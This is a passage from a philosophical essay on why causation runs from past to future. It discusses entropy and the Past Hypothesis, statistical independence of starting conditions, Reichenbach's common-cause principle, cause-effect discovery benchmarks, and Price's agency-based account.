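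Elga gives a counterexample to Lewis's account in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and at 8:05 it is cooked. According to Lewis, a small miracle before 8:00 could have stopped her, but it would take an enormous miracle after 8:05 to make a world in which she didn't crack the egg match ours from then on.

To test this, Elga reverses the velocity of every particle at 8:05 and lets Newton's laws run forwards. The cooked egg returns its heat to the pan and uncooks. Sound waves in the air and vibrations in the metal converge on the egg, squeeze it into a ball and throw it up into the shell, which closes around it.

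This takes extremely precise coordination. Of the many microscopic arrangements of particles that look like a cooked egg in a pan, only a tiny share, scattered thinly among the rest, behave this way. Elga infers that shifting a few molecules in the pan would be enough to prevent it. The shifted molecules knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads to the air, and the waves never form, so the egg stays in the pan and cools.

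He then reverses all the velocities again. If we follow the same small shift at 8:05 backwards in time, we get a past in which nobody cracked the egg. This world matches ours perfectly from 8:05 onwards and needs only one small miracle, so Lewis's ranking gives no reason to count it as less similar to ours than a world with a small miracle before 8:00. If the two worlds are equally similar to ours, we can't say that the past would have been the same had Gretta not cracked the egg.

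Lewis wrongly assumed that a world without the cracking would also lack its traces, so that a miracle would have to create them all at 8:05. In Elga's world the traces already exist by then, but they are all false, because the cracking never happened. Gretta remembers cracking the egg, and a neighbour has it on video. The egg actually began long ago as rotten slime in the pan and gradually became fresher.

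The example requires a system whose parts affect one another strongly enough for a small disturbance to spread. Elga thinks many everyday processes qualify, including shattering glass, boiling water and milk mixing into coffee. His world is absurd because eggs un-rot in it, but Lewis's ranking doesn't capture this absurdity, because the world breaks the laws no more than World 1 does.

### Entropy and the Past Hypothesis

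Physicists explain why eggs rot and don't un-rot by distinguishing two levels of description. A microstate specifies every particle exactly. A macrostate specifies only large-scale features such as temperature and pressure, so many microstates belong to the same macrostate. On Boltzmann's definition, the entropy of a macrostate is

S = k log W

where W measures how many microstates belong to it and k is a constant. Suppose a box contains 100 particles and we record only whether each is in the left or the right half. There is one way for all of them to be on the left, and there are about 10²⁹ ways for them to divide evenly. If the particles start on the left and wander about, they will almost certainly end up close to an even split, because nearly all the arrangements are like that.

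This reasoning has no direction in time. For example, nearly all the microstates of a cup of coffee with the cream half mixed in lead to a more thoroughly mixed cup ten minutes later. Because the laws are reversible, nearly all of them also come from a more thoroughly mixed cup ten minutes earlier, but the actual cup was less mixed then.

The same thing happens in the "baker's map", a mathematical model that *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (Ebtekar, 2021) uses in place of particles. The map stretches a square sideways, squashes it, cuts it into strips and stacks them. With ten strips, each step moves the first decimal digit of x to the front of y, so the point x = 0.374, y = 0.52 moves to x = 0.74, y = 0.352. We can undo any step by moving the digit back. Points that start in one small patch soon look evenly spread to anyone who measures them with limited precision, whether we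 run the map forwards or backwards from there.

To get the past right, we need a premise about the past. The Past Hypothesis is the claim that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, follows the philosopher David Albert in combining it with two others:

1. The dynamical laws are those of Newtonian mechanics.
2. Given a macrostate, the probability that the system is in some set of its microstates is proportional to the volume of that set. (The volume is in "phase space", which has a dimension for each coordinate of position and momentum.)
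3. The universe began in a state of very low entropy.

The first two are symmetric in time, but the third imposes a condition at only one end of history. Together, the three make it overwhelmingly probable that the half-mixed cream was less mixed before, and that a faint footprint was once sharper.

The Past Hypothesis also excludes Elga's world. As we trace that world back from 8:05, the region in which things run the wrong way keeps growing, until in the distant past it is huge. Entropy within it is higher the further back we go, so that universe had no low-entropy beginning.

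The Past Hypothesis does assume an asymmetry between past and future. But it is a claim about the universe that explains why coffee mixes and eggs rot, whereas "keep the past fixed" was only a rule for evaluating counterfactuals. It is harder to say why counterfactuals should respect the Past Hypothesis when Lewis allowed them to violate laws. The philosopher Barry Loewer argues that an assumption of randomness in the initial state is a law on Lewis's own account, which takes laws to be the generalisations that best summarise the world. If the low-entropy beginning is also a law, Elga's world violates it on an enormous scale.

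### Albert and Loewer's tree

Albert and Loewer call the three premises the Mentaculus, a name taken from the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*. They think it explains the direction of causation as well as that of entropy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of their argument, the universe's present macrostate is compatible with many more macroscopic futures than macroscopic pasts, so its possible histories form a tree that branches towards the future. Later events therefore depend counterfactually on the present in a way that earlier events don't. Whether someone tips over a glass this evening affects the carpet tomorrow, but the world could have reached this evening by much the same routes either way.

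Frisch objects that the tree may branch toward the past instead. High-entropy macrostates contain vastly more microstates than low-entropy ones, so ordinary processes tend to bring different histories together. Whether we pour cream into coffee quickly or drop by drop, the cup looks the same an hour later, so several macroscopic pasts lead to one macroscopic future.

Histories can merge, as when mixing and cooling erase differences, or split, as when a coin toss amplifies an imperceptible difference in the flick of a thumb. A defender of the tree could add that the macrostate of the universe includes far more than the cup, and that a splash on the saucer may still show how someone poured the cream, but this helps only as long as the splash lasts. I think Frisch's objection succeeds against any argument that simply counts branches, because nothing guarantees that more histories split than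 merge.

Ismael's version of the argument doesn't need the count. If we take the low-entropy beginning for granted, she argues, we can infer from the present macrostate every past event that has left a macroscopic record. A scar on a tree, for example, means that something injured the tree, whatever anyone now decides to do. Because those events are settled, changing something today can't alter their probabilities. There are no comparable records of the future, so the probabilities of future events can change. On her account, we can affect only the future for the same reason that we have records only of the past. Footprints, for example, are effects of a walk along the beach and will also be records of it.

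She applies this to Pearl's claim that the direction of causation comes from our choice of exogenous variables. Formally, we could cut a variable's ties to the future instead of the past, vary it, and look for changes in earlier variables. She argues that we would find none as long as we kept the low-entropy past fixed, so she calls Pearl's view incomplete.

Events that left no record pose a problem for this argument. Suppose a phone call last month gave Ann the idea of going to the beach today, and the only remaining trace of the call is a slight inclination in her brain that doesn't show up in the macrostate. The present macrostate and the low-entropy past don't determine whether the call took place, but if Ann goes to the beach, the call becomes more probable. An ordinary intervention removes this dependence by cutting her decision's ties to the past. The reversed procedure cuts its ties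 to the future instead, so the dependence remains. Ismael's argument explains why we can't affect the recorded past, which includes most of what people care about. For the unrecorded past, it still relies on the usual, forward-looking definition of an intervention.

Ebtekar goes further towards deriving Pearl's arrows. He builds a grid of cells whose visible states change according to the states around them and a hidden digit. Something like the baker's map gives each cell a fresh digit at every step. The full rules can be deterministic and reversible, but the changes look random to an observer who can't see the hidden digits. Ebtekar proves that if the starting state is suitably random, the visible states satisfy the causal Markov condition for a graph in which every arrow points from earlier to later.

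This proves that a world with reversible laws can have a Pearl-style causal structure at the level people observe. The proof depends on the randomness of the starting digits and on rules that Ebtekar designed for the purpose. In his model, the probabilistic description predicts the visible states just as well as the full microscopic description could. He notes that this does not seem to be quite true of the real world.

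### A stone falls into a pond

The physicist Carlo Rovelli thinks a stone falling into a pond shows how entropy gives interventions their direction. In his example, from *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022), the pond is quiet until the stone hits it at time 0. Circular waves then spread from the point of impact until they die away. If we suppose the stone hadn't fallen, the laws give two answers, as they did with the hammer.

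If the pond had the same past, it would stay flat after time 0, but if it had the same future, circular waves would spread across it although nothing had hit it. The laws allow a history that leads to these waves, in which ripples set out from the banks, close in on one spot at time 0, pass through it and spread out again. We reject this history because undisturbed ponds settle down, and this one would have had to start rippling on its own.

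The settling has a direction because the stone and the pond start out of balance. A 100-gram stone falling at 5 m/s has a kinetic energy of 1.25 joules. The typical thermal energy of a molecule is around kT (Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature), which is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules in a pond at 20 °C. The stone has some 10²⁰ times as much, so energy will almost certainly pass from the stone to the water. The energy first takes the organised form of waves, and friction then spreads it among the molecules as heat. The waves follow the impact because they are a stage in this return to balance.

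If the stone's energy were only about kT, the imbalance would disappear. The water molecules would jostle the stone as much as it jostled them, and its arrival would leave no detectable mark. Rovelli concludes that there would then be no direction of time and nothing we could identify as an effect.

Ripples that spread from a stone are as well coordinated as ripples converging from the banks would be, and nobody finds them improbable. The improbability of so much coordination therefore doesn't explain why ripples don't converge. Price calls it a double standard to demand an explanation of the coordination in converging ripples but not in spreading ones. Rovelli avoids this double standard because he takes the low entropy of the past as a fact about our universe and doesn't try to derive it from probability.

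He also offers what he calls a proof that all causation works like this. He argues that causation has a direction in time, and that the growth of entropy is the only source of such a direction compatible with physics, so causation must get its direction from the growth of entropy. The argument is valid, but Maudlin would deny the second premise, since he thinks time itself has a direction. The pond example is better evidence than the proof, because it shows how causation depends on entropy in a particular case.

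Rovelli extends the account to people who make choices. A choice is a process in which one macrostate can lead to two different macroscopic futures. Once the choice is made, there is new macroscopic information about which future came about, and he argues that any agent must turn some useful energy into heat to produce this information. Deciding therefore has the same direction in time as a pond settling down.

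### Single particles

These accounts explain influence at the scale of eggs, ponds and people by grouping microstates together, which an exact description of every particle doesn't do. Ismael says that the asymmetry appears only when we describe the world macroscopically. Rovelli makes the same point about two stones that collide without friction or heating. If they hadn't collided, he says, we could equally suppose that they would always have had their earlier velocities or always their later ones. He thinks that if we still say the collision caused the later velocities, it is because our own thinking runs in the direction of increasing entropy.

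Not every reversible law would leave the matter so open. In an example that Rovelli credits to Robert Spekkens, a system starts with two quantities A and B and ends with

C = A
D = A + B

Suppose a law turns earlier values A and B into later values C = A and D = A + B. We can also calculate backwards, since A = C and B = D − C. Changing A while keeping B fixed changes D, but changing D while keeping C fixed changes only B. So A influences D when we calculate forwards, but D doesn't influence A when we calculate backwards. If the basic laws were like this, dependence would be asymmetric, and we wouldn't need entropy to explain the asymmetry. Rovelli says that classical and quantum mechanics don't work this way, because they are time-reversal invariant and this law isn't.

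Electric charges may be an exception to the claim that single particles have no causal direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, physicists who treat microscopic charges classically represent an accelerating charge as radiating energy into the surrounding field, not drawing energy from it. If this single-particle asymmetry in time is real and has to do with causation, an explanation that applies only to large collections of particles is incomplete. But Earman doubts that anyone has clearly stated what we observe in such cases. He accepts that radio waves spread out from an antenna and practically never converge on one, and notes that most people explain this statistically, as they do for water waves. He doesn't know whether the same is true of a single electron.

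## Independent starting conditions and the direction of causation

Entropy is a property of large collections of particles, so it can't give a direction to a process with only a few parts. Statistical independence can, because it needs only two quantities and enough repetitions to see how they vary together. It can also help identify the cause in an equation that doesn't include time.

### The flagpole and its shadow

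When the sun is at an angle A above the horizon, a flagpole of height H casts a shadow of length

S = H / tan A

We can also write H = S tan A and work out the height from the shadow. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain a fact is to derive it from laws and particular conditions. Frisch recalls in *Causal Explanation in Physics* that, on this account, the shadow explains the height of the pole just as well as the height explains the shadow.

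Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, uses independence to address the problem. Suppose half the poles in a town are 5 metres tall and half are 10, and we measure each shadow at a random moment, when the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5. The pole's height and the sun's angle are then independent, but the shadow's length depends on both. A 20-metre shadow occurs only with a tall pole and a low sun. If we instead treat the shadow and the angle as the equation's inputs, we have to suppose that they are coordinated, so that 20-metre shadows occur only when the sun is low.

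Weinberger, Williams and Woodward's *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation* gives the general rule that if X and Y are independent of each other but Z depends on each of them, we should infer that X and Y cause Z. Rain, the sprinkler and the wet grass fit this pattern.

Elliott and Lange (2021), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, doubt that causal direction rests on such patterns. In their example, someone blows up flagpoles over the course of a day, so that the height of the poles we measure happens to be correlated with the angle of the sun. The shadows still depend on the poles, not the reverse, even though pole height and sun angle are no longer independent.

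In *Responses*, Woodward (2022) answers that if all three quantities are dependent, his rule doesn't apply and we need other evidence. He also denies that statistics alone could establish a direction. He quotes Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out", meaning that we combine probabilities with some causal knowledge to get more causal knowledge. This is a fair defence of the rule as a method of inference. But the example of the exploding flagpoles shows that the direction in a particular case can't consist in the independence of those few quantities. Someone who wants to base causation on independence has to look further back, to the demolition crew and whatever decided its timetable.

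### A reversible law for two bits

The flagpole equation isn't a dynamical law, but independence can also give a direction to laws that are completely reversible. Take a device that stores two bits, a and b, each either 0 or 1. At each step it keeps the first bit and replaces the second with a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same:

(a, b) → (a, a XOR b)

A second step restores the original pair. For example, (1, 1) becomes (1, 0), which becomes (1, 1) again. The same rule can therefore be used to calculate both forwards and backwards.

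Now suppose the two input bits are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.9:

| Input | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.81 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.09 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.09 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 0 |

The output bits are strongly dependent. The second is 1 with probability 0.1 when the first is 1, and with probability 0.9 when the first is 0. Someone with a record of many runs who didn't know which end of each run came first could guess that the independent pair was the input.

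If both input bits are fair, all four pairs have a probability of 1/4 before and after the step. The bits are then independent both before and after, and the direction disappears. The direction therefore came from inputs that were independent and also biased, not from the law alone or independence alone.

The device also shows a small-scale version of increasing entropy. The uncertainty about the pair, measured in bits, is 0.94 both before and after. But someone who tracked each bit separately and ignored the correlation would get a total of 0.94 before and 1.15 after. If both bits are fair, the total starts at its maximum of 2 and can't rise.

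### Reichenbach's principle

Independent starting conditions also support a common way of reasoning about the past. If two later quantities each depend on some of the starting ones, and all the starting ones are independent, the later two can be correlated only if they have a starting quantity in common. Hans Reichenbach made this pattern into a principle. Suppose A and B are correlated, but neither causes the other:

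P(A and B) > P(A)P(B)

Then, according to Reichenbach, they have a common cause C in their past that screens them off from each other:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C)P(B | C)

The 100 days of barometer readings fit this if the air pressure was low on 25 of them. Suppose that on each of those days the needle had a 0.8 probability of dropping and a storm had an independent 0.8 probability of following, and that neither happened on other days. We should then expect 20 drops, 20 storms and 16 days with both, as in the record.

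Reichenbach thought this pattern has a direction in time. Two correlated events may have a screening-off event only in their past, or one in their past and another in their future, but never one only in their future. The philosopher Phil Dowe uses this asymmetry to complete a different theory of causation. He defines causal interactions as exchanges of conserved quantities such as energy, but an exchange of energy looks the same whichever side we call the cause. He therefore gives a process the direction of the one-sided forks it belongs to, or of most forks in the surrounding network.

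Reichenbach's principle fails, or at least needs revision, for entangled particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Wiseman and Eric Cavalcanti show that the predictions of quantum mechanics jointly conflict with three assumptions: no cause acts faster than light, experimenters can choose freely what to measure, and correlated events that don't cause each other have a common cause that screens them off. Some physicists keep the third assumption by allowing influences that travel faster than light or backwards in time. Christopher Wood and Robert Spekkens found that such models must be finely tuned so that some of these influences don't show up in the probabilities. The principle is therefore a poor candidate for a law of nature, though it works very well in cases like the barometer.

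### Two detectors and two black holes

In 2016, physicists announced that the two LIGO detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, had picked up gravitational waves. The signals matched very closely, and the researchers inferred that both came from the same collision of two black holes.

They could not have derived this from the laws of general relativity and the present state of the world. As the Encyclopedia points out, that would require the exact state of a region many light-years across, and they had data from only two places on earth. They also needed a reason to reject another history that fits both the laws and the data, in which a gravitational wave came in from the remote past, converged on the spot where the black holes were supposed to be, and spread out again. Such a wave would require starting conditions in far-apart regions to match perfectly for no reason, so we can dismiss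 it if starting conditions are independent.

We infer that stars exist by the same reasoning. In his earlier article, Frisch notes that light from a star arrives at different places with the same spectrum and with waves so well matched that they can interfere. A source-free field that happened to converge and spread out again could produce the same light, but this would explain one set of widely separated coincidences by an earlier and even more widely separated set, which the philosopher Elliott Sober calls "explanatory buck passing". Frisch compares the astronomer to a detective who finds similar plastic toys at the scenes of several bank robberies and suspects a single gang. He treats Reichenbach's principle as a guide that we can set aside when separate causes would explain the evidence better.

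Nobody finds correlated *final* conditions suspicious. The waves that spread from the black holes will remain correlated across enormous distances forever, as we expect of the effects of a collision.

### Outgoing and incoming waves

Physicists often calculate with a Green's function, which gives a system's response to a disturbance at a single point, such as the rings a pebble makes in a pond. If the equations are linear, the response to many pebbles is the sum of the separate responses, plus any waves that don't come from a pebble. The wave equation allows two kinds of Green's function, one in which rings spread out after the disturbance and one in which they close in before it. Earman's two ways of writing the electromagnetic field correspond to these.

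Suppose one pebble falls into a calm pond. The outgoing description has only rings that spread from the pebble. The incoming description has rings that converge on the spot where the pebble will land, plus a second set of waves that cancels them exactly, so the water stays flat until the impact. After the impact, the second set becomes the spreading rings we see. Both descriptions give the same water height at every place and time.

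Frisch uses Pearl's framework to choose between the outgoing and incoming models. He treats a Green's function as a structural equation, and the pebble and the source-free waves as exogenous variables. In the outgoing model, the source-free waves are those present at the start, and they are independent of where the pebble falls. In the incoming model, the source-free waves have to match the time and place of the pebble exactly. Only the outgoing model satisfies the assumption that exogenous variables are independent of each other.

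Norton disagrees that this makes causes part of physics. In *Is there an independent principle of causality in physics* (2009), he responds to Frisch's related argument about dispersion, in which a material affects different frequencies of light differently. He argues that reversible laws can't support a principle that distinguishes past from future, so physicists have to add the distinction by stipulating asymmetric boundary conditions. Calling such a condition "causality" only labels a fact they have already assumed.

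Frisch accepts that converging waves are possible, since a ring of perfect mirrors could produce them. His causal principle therefore doesn't forbid anything that the laws allow, and he defends it as a way to infer and explain. Norton seems right that the asymmetry enters through the boundary conditions. But the fact Frisch calls "causal" is general and has a lot of content, because without it we could learn nothing about black holes from two detectors.

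Independence also gives us a reason, which the laws don't, to hold the past fixed when we work out the effects of an action. If people drop pebbles at random into many ponds, the waves beforehand are the same on average whether or not a pebble falls, but the waves afterwards differ. Likewise, if a coin toss decides whether a hammer strikes one of two colliding balls, the blow will be independent of the incoming velocities but correlated with the outgoing ones. Holding the incoming velocities fixed therefore matches what we would find over many trials.

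This kind of explanation applies to single atoms as well as ponds. Frisch mentions that an atom emits a photon without absorbing one far more often than it absorbs one without emitting any. An atom can absorb a photon only if the photon's energy matches the atom. Photons that arrive independently rarely match, but an emitted photon always does because it came from the atom.

### Screening off from the future

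The philosopher Frank Arntzenius raised a difficulty for Reichenbach in 1992. If the laws are deterministic and C screens off A from B, then some later condition C\* holds exactly when C did, because the later state of the world fixes the earlier one. Since C\* occurs in the same cases as C, it also screens off A from B, so every fork closed by a past event seems to be closed by a future one too.

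According to the Encyclopedia, Woodward replies that the later condition will usually be scattered and unnatural. If a pebble makes two corks bob, the past event that screens off one cork's motion from the other's is the pebble hitting the water at one spot. A minute later, the corresponding condition is a complicated combination of ripples along every bank, slight warmth in the water and sound in the air. No instrument responds to that combination as a unit. If we require variables to stand for localised events, the asymmetry returns.

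This reply works only where causes disperse. Suppose a three-bit version of the two-bit device keeps a and replaces b₁ and b₂ with a XOR b₁ and a XOR b₂. If a is fair, and b₁ and b₂ are each 1 with probability 0.9, the two new bits are correlated, and a screens them off from each other. But the device still holds a afterwards, in the same place, so the later screening-off event is as simple and local as the earlier one.

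The three inputs are nevertheless independent of one another, unlike the three outputs, so independence still distinguishes one end of the process from the other. It seems a more secure basis for the direction of causation than screening off, which also relies on effects tending to spread out.

### Does independence explain causation, or causation independence?

Most participants in this debate accept that starting conditions are independent in a way that final conditions aren't. They disagree about whether this independence explains the direction of causation or is explained by it. Paul Horwich, David Papineau and others start from the random microstates that physicists assume to explain the growth of entropy. They derive independence from this randomness, and then use independence to explain the direction of causation. Pearl objects that the assumption of independence is itself causal.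 Hausman and Woodward hold that initial values are uncorrelated because they have no common causes in their past.

Scientific practice gives this second view some support, since nobody expects every "initial" state to have independent parts. If we take noon on a stormy day as the initial time, the barometer reading and the clouds are already correlated, because the pressure has affected both. Weinberger and colleagues mention the standard assumption that the velocities of two molecules in a dilute gas are independent just before they collide. Nobody assumes this about two molecules that have just collided. The obvious criterion for which quantities should be independent is that they have no shared history, which means no shared causes.

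But the view also assumes part of what we wanted to explain. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun have a common effect, the shadow, but no common cause that matters here. We still need to explain why two things become correlated when they have a common cause in their past, but not when they have a common effect in their future. Saying that causes work forwards only restates this asymmetry.

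Horwich and Papineau can avoid talking about shared histories by starting from the beginning of the universe. If the exact initial microstate was random apart from its low entropy, the laws determine which later quantities are correlated, and we don't have to mention causes. This leaves the random beginning unexplained, but so far nobody has explained it in terms of causes either. The causal view describes how researchers decide which variables to treat as independent, but the physical view has a better chance of explaining why those decisions work.

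### Statistical time

In *Causality*, Pearl defines a "statistical time" as any ordering of the variables that agrees with at least one of the simplest causal models that fit their probabilities. He conjectures that in most natural phenomena, physical time agrees with at least one statistical time. If he is right, someone who lost the dates from a set of measurements could sometimes recover their order from the correlations.

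How well this works depends on the process. If one quantity changes at random and each value depends only on the one before, statistical time can run either forwards or backwards. If two quantities influence each other from one moment to the next and have independent disturbances, statistical time generally runs only forwards. We can also describe the same data with equations that run backwards, but their disturbances will be correlated.

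However, Pearl noticed that the result depends on which variables we use. In the two-bit device, suppose we record the first bit and whether the bits differ, instead of the two bits themselves. We then get a and a XOR b before the step, which are dependent, and a and b after it, which are independent. The new variables contain the same information as the old ones, but they reverse the statistical direction.

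Pearl speculated that statistical time agrees with physical time because of the variables people choose, and that we may have come to prefer variables that make prediction easy. Our variables may also be special for physical reasons. Each bit is in a definite place, where something can act on it alone, but whether two distant bits differ is not a fact about any one place. Woodward's reply to Arntzenius appeals to locality in the same way. This argument must also assume that independence holds between variables at different places, and not between arbitrary mixtures of those variables.

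### Starting states that contain no information about the laws

*Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (Janzing and colleagues, 2015) extends independence from pairs of variables to a state and the law that acts on it. The paper measures the information in a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A starting state is algorithmically independent of the law if knowing the law doesn't help us write a shorter program for the state.

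Light falling on a face illustrates the idea. The incoming light contains no information about the shape of the face, but the reflected light contains enough to make a portrait. If the process were reversed, light rays would have to arrive from all directions with the portrait encoded in them, and the face would remove it.

If a state is independent of a reversible law, the law can't make it more than slightly simpler, which is a version of increasing entropy. Suppose the law turned a complicated state s into a much simpler state s′. We could then describe s briefly to anyone who knew the law, by giving them s′ and telling them to calculate backwards. Knowing the law would therefore shorten the description of s, which independence rules out.

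The principle also implies that the probabilities of a cause contain no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. For example, we shouldn't be able to learn how altitude affects temperature from the distribution of altitudes in a country. But the distribution of temperatures may contain information about both the altitudes and the mechanism. No algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program in every case, so the principle can guide statistical methods, but we can't check it directly. Like the others, it assumes that the starting state is special in a way the final state isn't.

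### Running the world backwards

Price and Farr disagree about which way causation would go in a world where everything runs in reverse, if its direction depends on independence. Price thinks it would go the opposite way from ours, and that intelligent creatures there would remember what we call the future. Farr thinks causation would keep its direction, because the same end of each process would still have the independent variables.

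Williams (2022) rejects both answers in *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal*. Like Elga's uncooking egg, everything in a world of falling entropy depends on coordination so precise that almost any change would ruin it. If someone opened an office window, entropy would begin to rise nearby, and the region of rising entropy would grow until it covered everything.

The coordination also has to fit the exact laws. Almost any low-entropy state of a gas will lead to higher entropy, even if we slightly alter the forces between molecules, but a state that leads to lower entropy under one set of forces will almost never do so under another. So the states in a reversed world depend on the laws in the way that Janzing and colleagues exclude.

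Williams argues that causal claims are about what would happen under interventions, and that no realistic intervention can occur in the reversed world without turning it into one where entropy rises. He concludes that our causal concepts developed in a world with a lot of independence and we can't trust them in a world without it. He prefers this to another possible conclusion, which is less modest, that the reversed world contains no causes.

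The bolder conclusion doesn't quite follow. An intervention always leads to a different history from the actual one, and it isn't clear why entropy has to fall in that history too. Heating a sealed gas in the reversed world might still raise its pressure, in which case temperature would affect pressure on Woodward's account. Williams's argument does show that such a world would be almost useless to an experimenter, since she couldn't use any record of what had happened so far to predict what her intervention would do.

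He also objects that Farr must deny that a particle's momentum and spin are real, causally relevant properties of an instant, although physicists rely on both in a great many explanations. Farr avoids putting effects before causes by treating a history and its reverse as two descriptions of the same events, but momentum and spin differ between the two descriptions.

### Telling cause from effect in data

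Independence should also help to find causes in ordinary data. In the hardest case, which has only two variables, nobody can determine the direction of causation without interventions or extra assumptions (*Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, 2025).

Like the two models of rain and wet grass, some models fit the same observations perfectly but give different predictions for interventions. Let X and Y both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and compare

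Y = 0.5X + U
X = 0.5Y + V

where U is independent of X in the first model, V is independent of Y in the second, and both follow a bell curve with variance 0.75. Each model gives a correlation of 0.5 and exactly the same probabilities for every pair of values.

Outside this special case, independence can reveal the direction. Suppose a red die and a blue die are rolled, and X is the red number and Y the total. Y is X plus a number from 1 to 6, so the scatter of Y around X is the same for every X. But the scatter of X depends on Y, since a total of 2 means that the red die shows 1, while a total of 7 leaves all six numbers equally likely. This difference suggests that X is the cause. Many methods test for it. As Woodward stresses, they assume that the variables have no common cause and that the noise simply adds to the effect.

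Researchers usually test such methods on the Tübingen cause–effect pairs, 108 real datasets in which experts know the direction of causation. One pair is the altitude and rainfall of various places. Guessing would get about half of the pairs right. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) reports that of the six methods Joris Mooij and colleagues tried in 2016, one got about 70% right and the others between 40% and 60%. The two newer methods it tests on 98 of the pairs scored 54.1% and 66.3%.

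Published scores are hard to compare because, according to *One Ruler* (2026), researchers have used different subsets of the pairs, weighted them differently, and adjusted their methods after seeing the results. Some also let a method give no answer for a pair when its confidence was low. The SLOPE method had a published accuracy of 82.4%, but scored 77.2% when required to give an answer for every pair.

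*FoundCause* (2026) introduces a neural network for causal discovery and compares it with other methods on 102 pairs. The weighted score gives less weight to pairs that come from the same source:

| Method | Pairs correct | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 76.5% | 68.4% |
| CDFM | 67.6% | 57.4% |
| SLOPPY | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| RECI | 58.8% | 63.7% |
| DirectLiNGAM | 49.0% | 49.8% |

FoundCause got 78 of the 102 pairs right, and coin tosses would rarely get more than 61. So data collected without intervening does contain information about causal direction. It is less certain that the methods find this information through independence. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that in this collection, causes take discrete values more often than effects do. A method could score above chance just by choosing the more discrete variable as the cause, though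 discreteness has nothing to do with how causes work. The same study calls the Tübingen pairs the only real-world test of this kind, so researchers can't easily check whether a method relies on features peculiar to this collection.

### A molecule in equilibrium

Independent starting conditions matter less once a system has settled down, because its state no longer shows how it started. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (Del Tatto, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation in simulations of tryptophan, an amino acid, in water. At equilibrium, each change happens as often as its reverse, so a film of the molecule would look equally normal played forwards or backwards. The correlation between X now and Y later therefore equals the correlation between Y now and X later.

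The researchers used a subtler measure, transfer entropy, which quantifies how much X helps to predict the later value of Y when the present value of Y is already known. Transfer entropy can be asymmetric even at equilibrium. One of the angles in the molecule helped to predict another, but the second angle barely helped to predict the first. A toy model with three states shows how this can happen. X has a different value in each state, while Y has the same value in two of them. X therefore helps to predict Y by distinguishing the two states in which Y is the same, but Y adds no information once X is known. Asymmetry also arises when X changes much more slowly than Y.

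Del Tatto and colleagues tested whether transfer entropy from X to Y shows that X causes Y. They built two models with a third variable, Z, which they left out of the analysis. X and Y had exactly the same equilibrium probabilities in both models, and the transfer entropy from X to Y was much the same. They then set X to one of two values, left the other variables alone, and compared what happened to Y. In the first model, the choice of value affected Y for a long time. In the second, the effect disappeared much sooner than the transfer entropy suggested, because most of the long-term connection between X and Y came from Z, which influenced both.

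The interventions revealed a difference that observing X and Y had not. However, the researchers chose to set X at the start of each run and calculate forwards. The equilibrium statistics are the same in both directions of time, so someone could set X at the end of a run and calculate backwards in the same way, and the effects on Y would then come before the intervention on X.

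## Whether the asymmetry belongs to agents or to the world

Del Tatto and colleagues set X at the start of each run because experimenters choose how a trial begins and then observe how it ends. Some philosophers think the direction of causation comes from this fact about experimenters, and from similar facts about anyone who makes plans. According to this view, called perspectivalism, physical events depend on each other in both directions, and causation seems to run one way because we deliberate and act in time.

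### What a decision can settle

The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who suggested that the difference between cause and effect arises "from the situation when we are deliberating" (quoted in Norsen and Price 2021, *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism*).

Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, describes how someone making a decision divides the world in two. One part contains everything her decision could settle, whether directly, like lighting the stove, or indirectly, like having a warm kitchen. The other contains everything she treats as given. This must include whatever she knows or could find out before she decides, because she can't treat the same thing both as information for her choice and as a result of it.

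People have memories and records of the past but not of the future, so they treat nearly all of the past as given. Suppose the laws of physics connect a lit stove at noon as firmly with the state of the world at eleven as with its state at one. Before deciding whether to light the stove, Ann could check the kitchen temperature at eleven, but not the temperature at one, so she thinks of lighting it as a way to affect only the later temperature. According to Price, when she says the stove causes the warmth, she is describing a two-way relation from her own position.

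Price and the philosopher Peter Menzies developed this view in 1993 by comparing causation to colour. On a familiar theory, something is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions. Menzies and Price proposed, roughly, that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B.

Menzies and Price's agency theory, like Woodward's theory, faces a charge of circularity, because bringing something about means causing it. They answered that children learn what it is to bring something about by doing it, just as they learn what looks red by looking at red things. Price now prefers to explain why creatures like us came to talk about causation, rather than define it. He can mention actions and their effects in this explanation, as long as our ancestors could act before they had words for acting. This avoids the circle, but it doesn't explain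 what makes causal claims true.

The theory also allows for causes before there were agents. We call ancient sunsets red by applying our present standard to them, and we can apply our standard for causes in the same way. Earthquakes are a harder case because nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price said that earthquakes resemble situations that people can manipulate. Woodward objected that small models often leave out processes that matter at larger scales, so a model "resembles" an earthquake only if the same causes are at work in both. Price replied that Woodward also has to extend causal claims from the laboratory to the inside of the sun, and that he and Menzies can use whatever principles Woodward relies on. This reply seems fair, but it doesn't establish which direction causation runs in remote places.

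### Changing the past and the future together

Pearl's remark that causality disappears from a model of the whole universe fits Price's view. If causes require interventions, and interventions require something outside the system, then causation can't be fundamental. Price finds the same dependence in Einstein's principle that "external influence on A has no direct influence on B", which assumes that something outside A can act on it.

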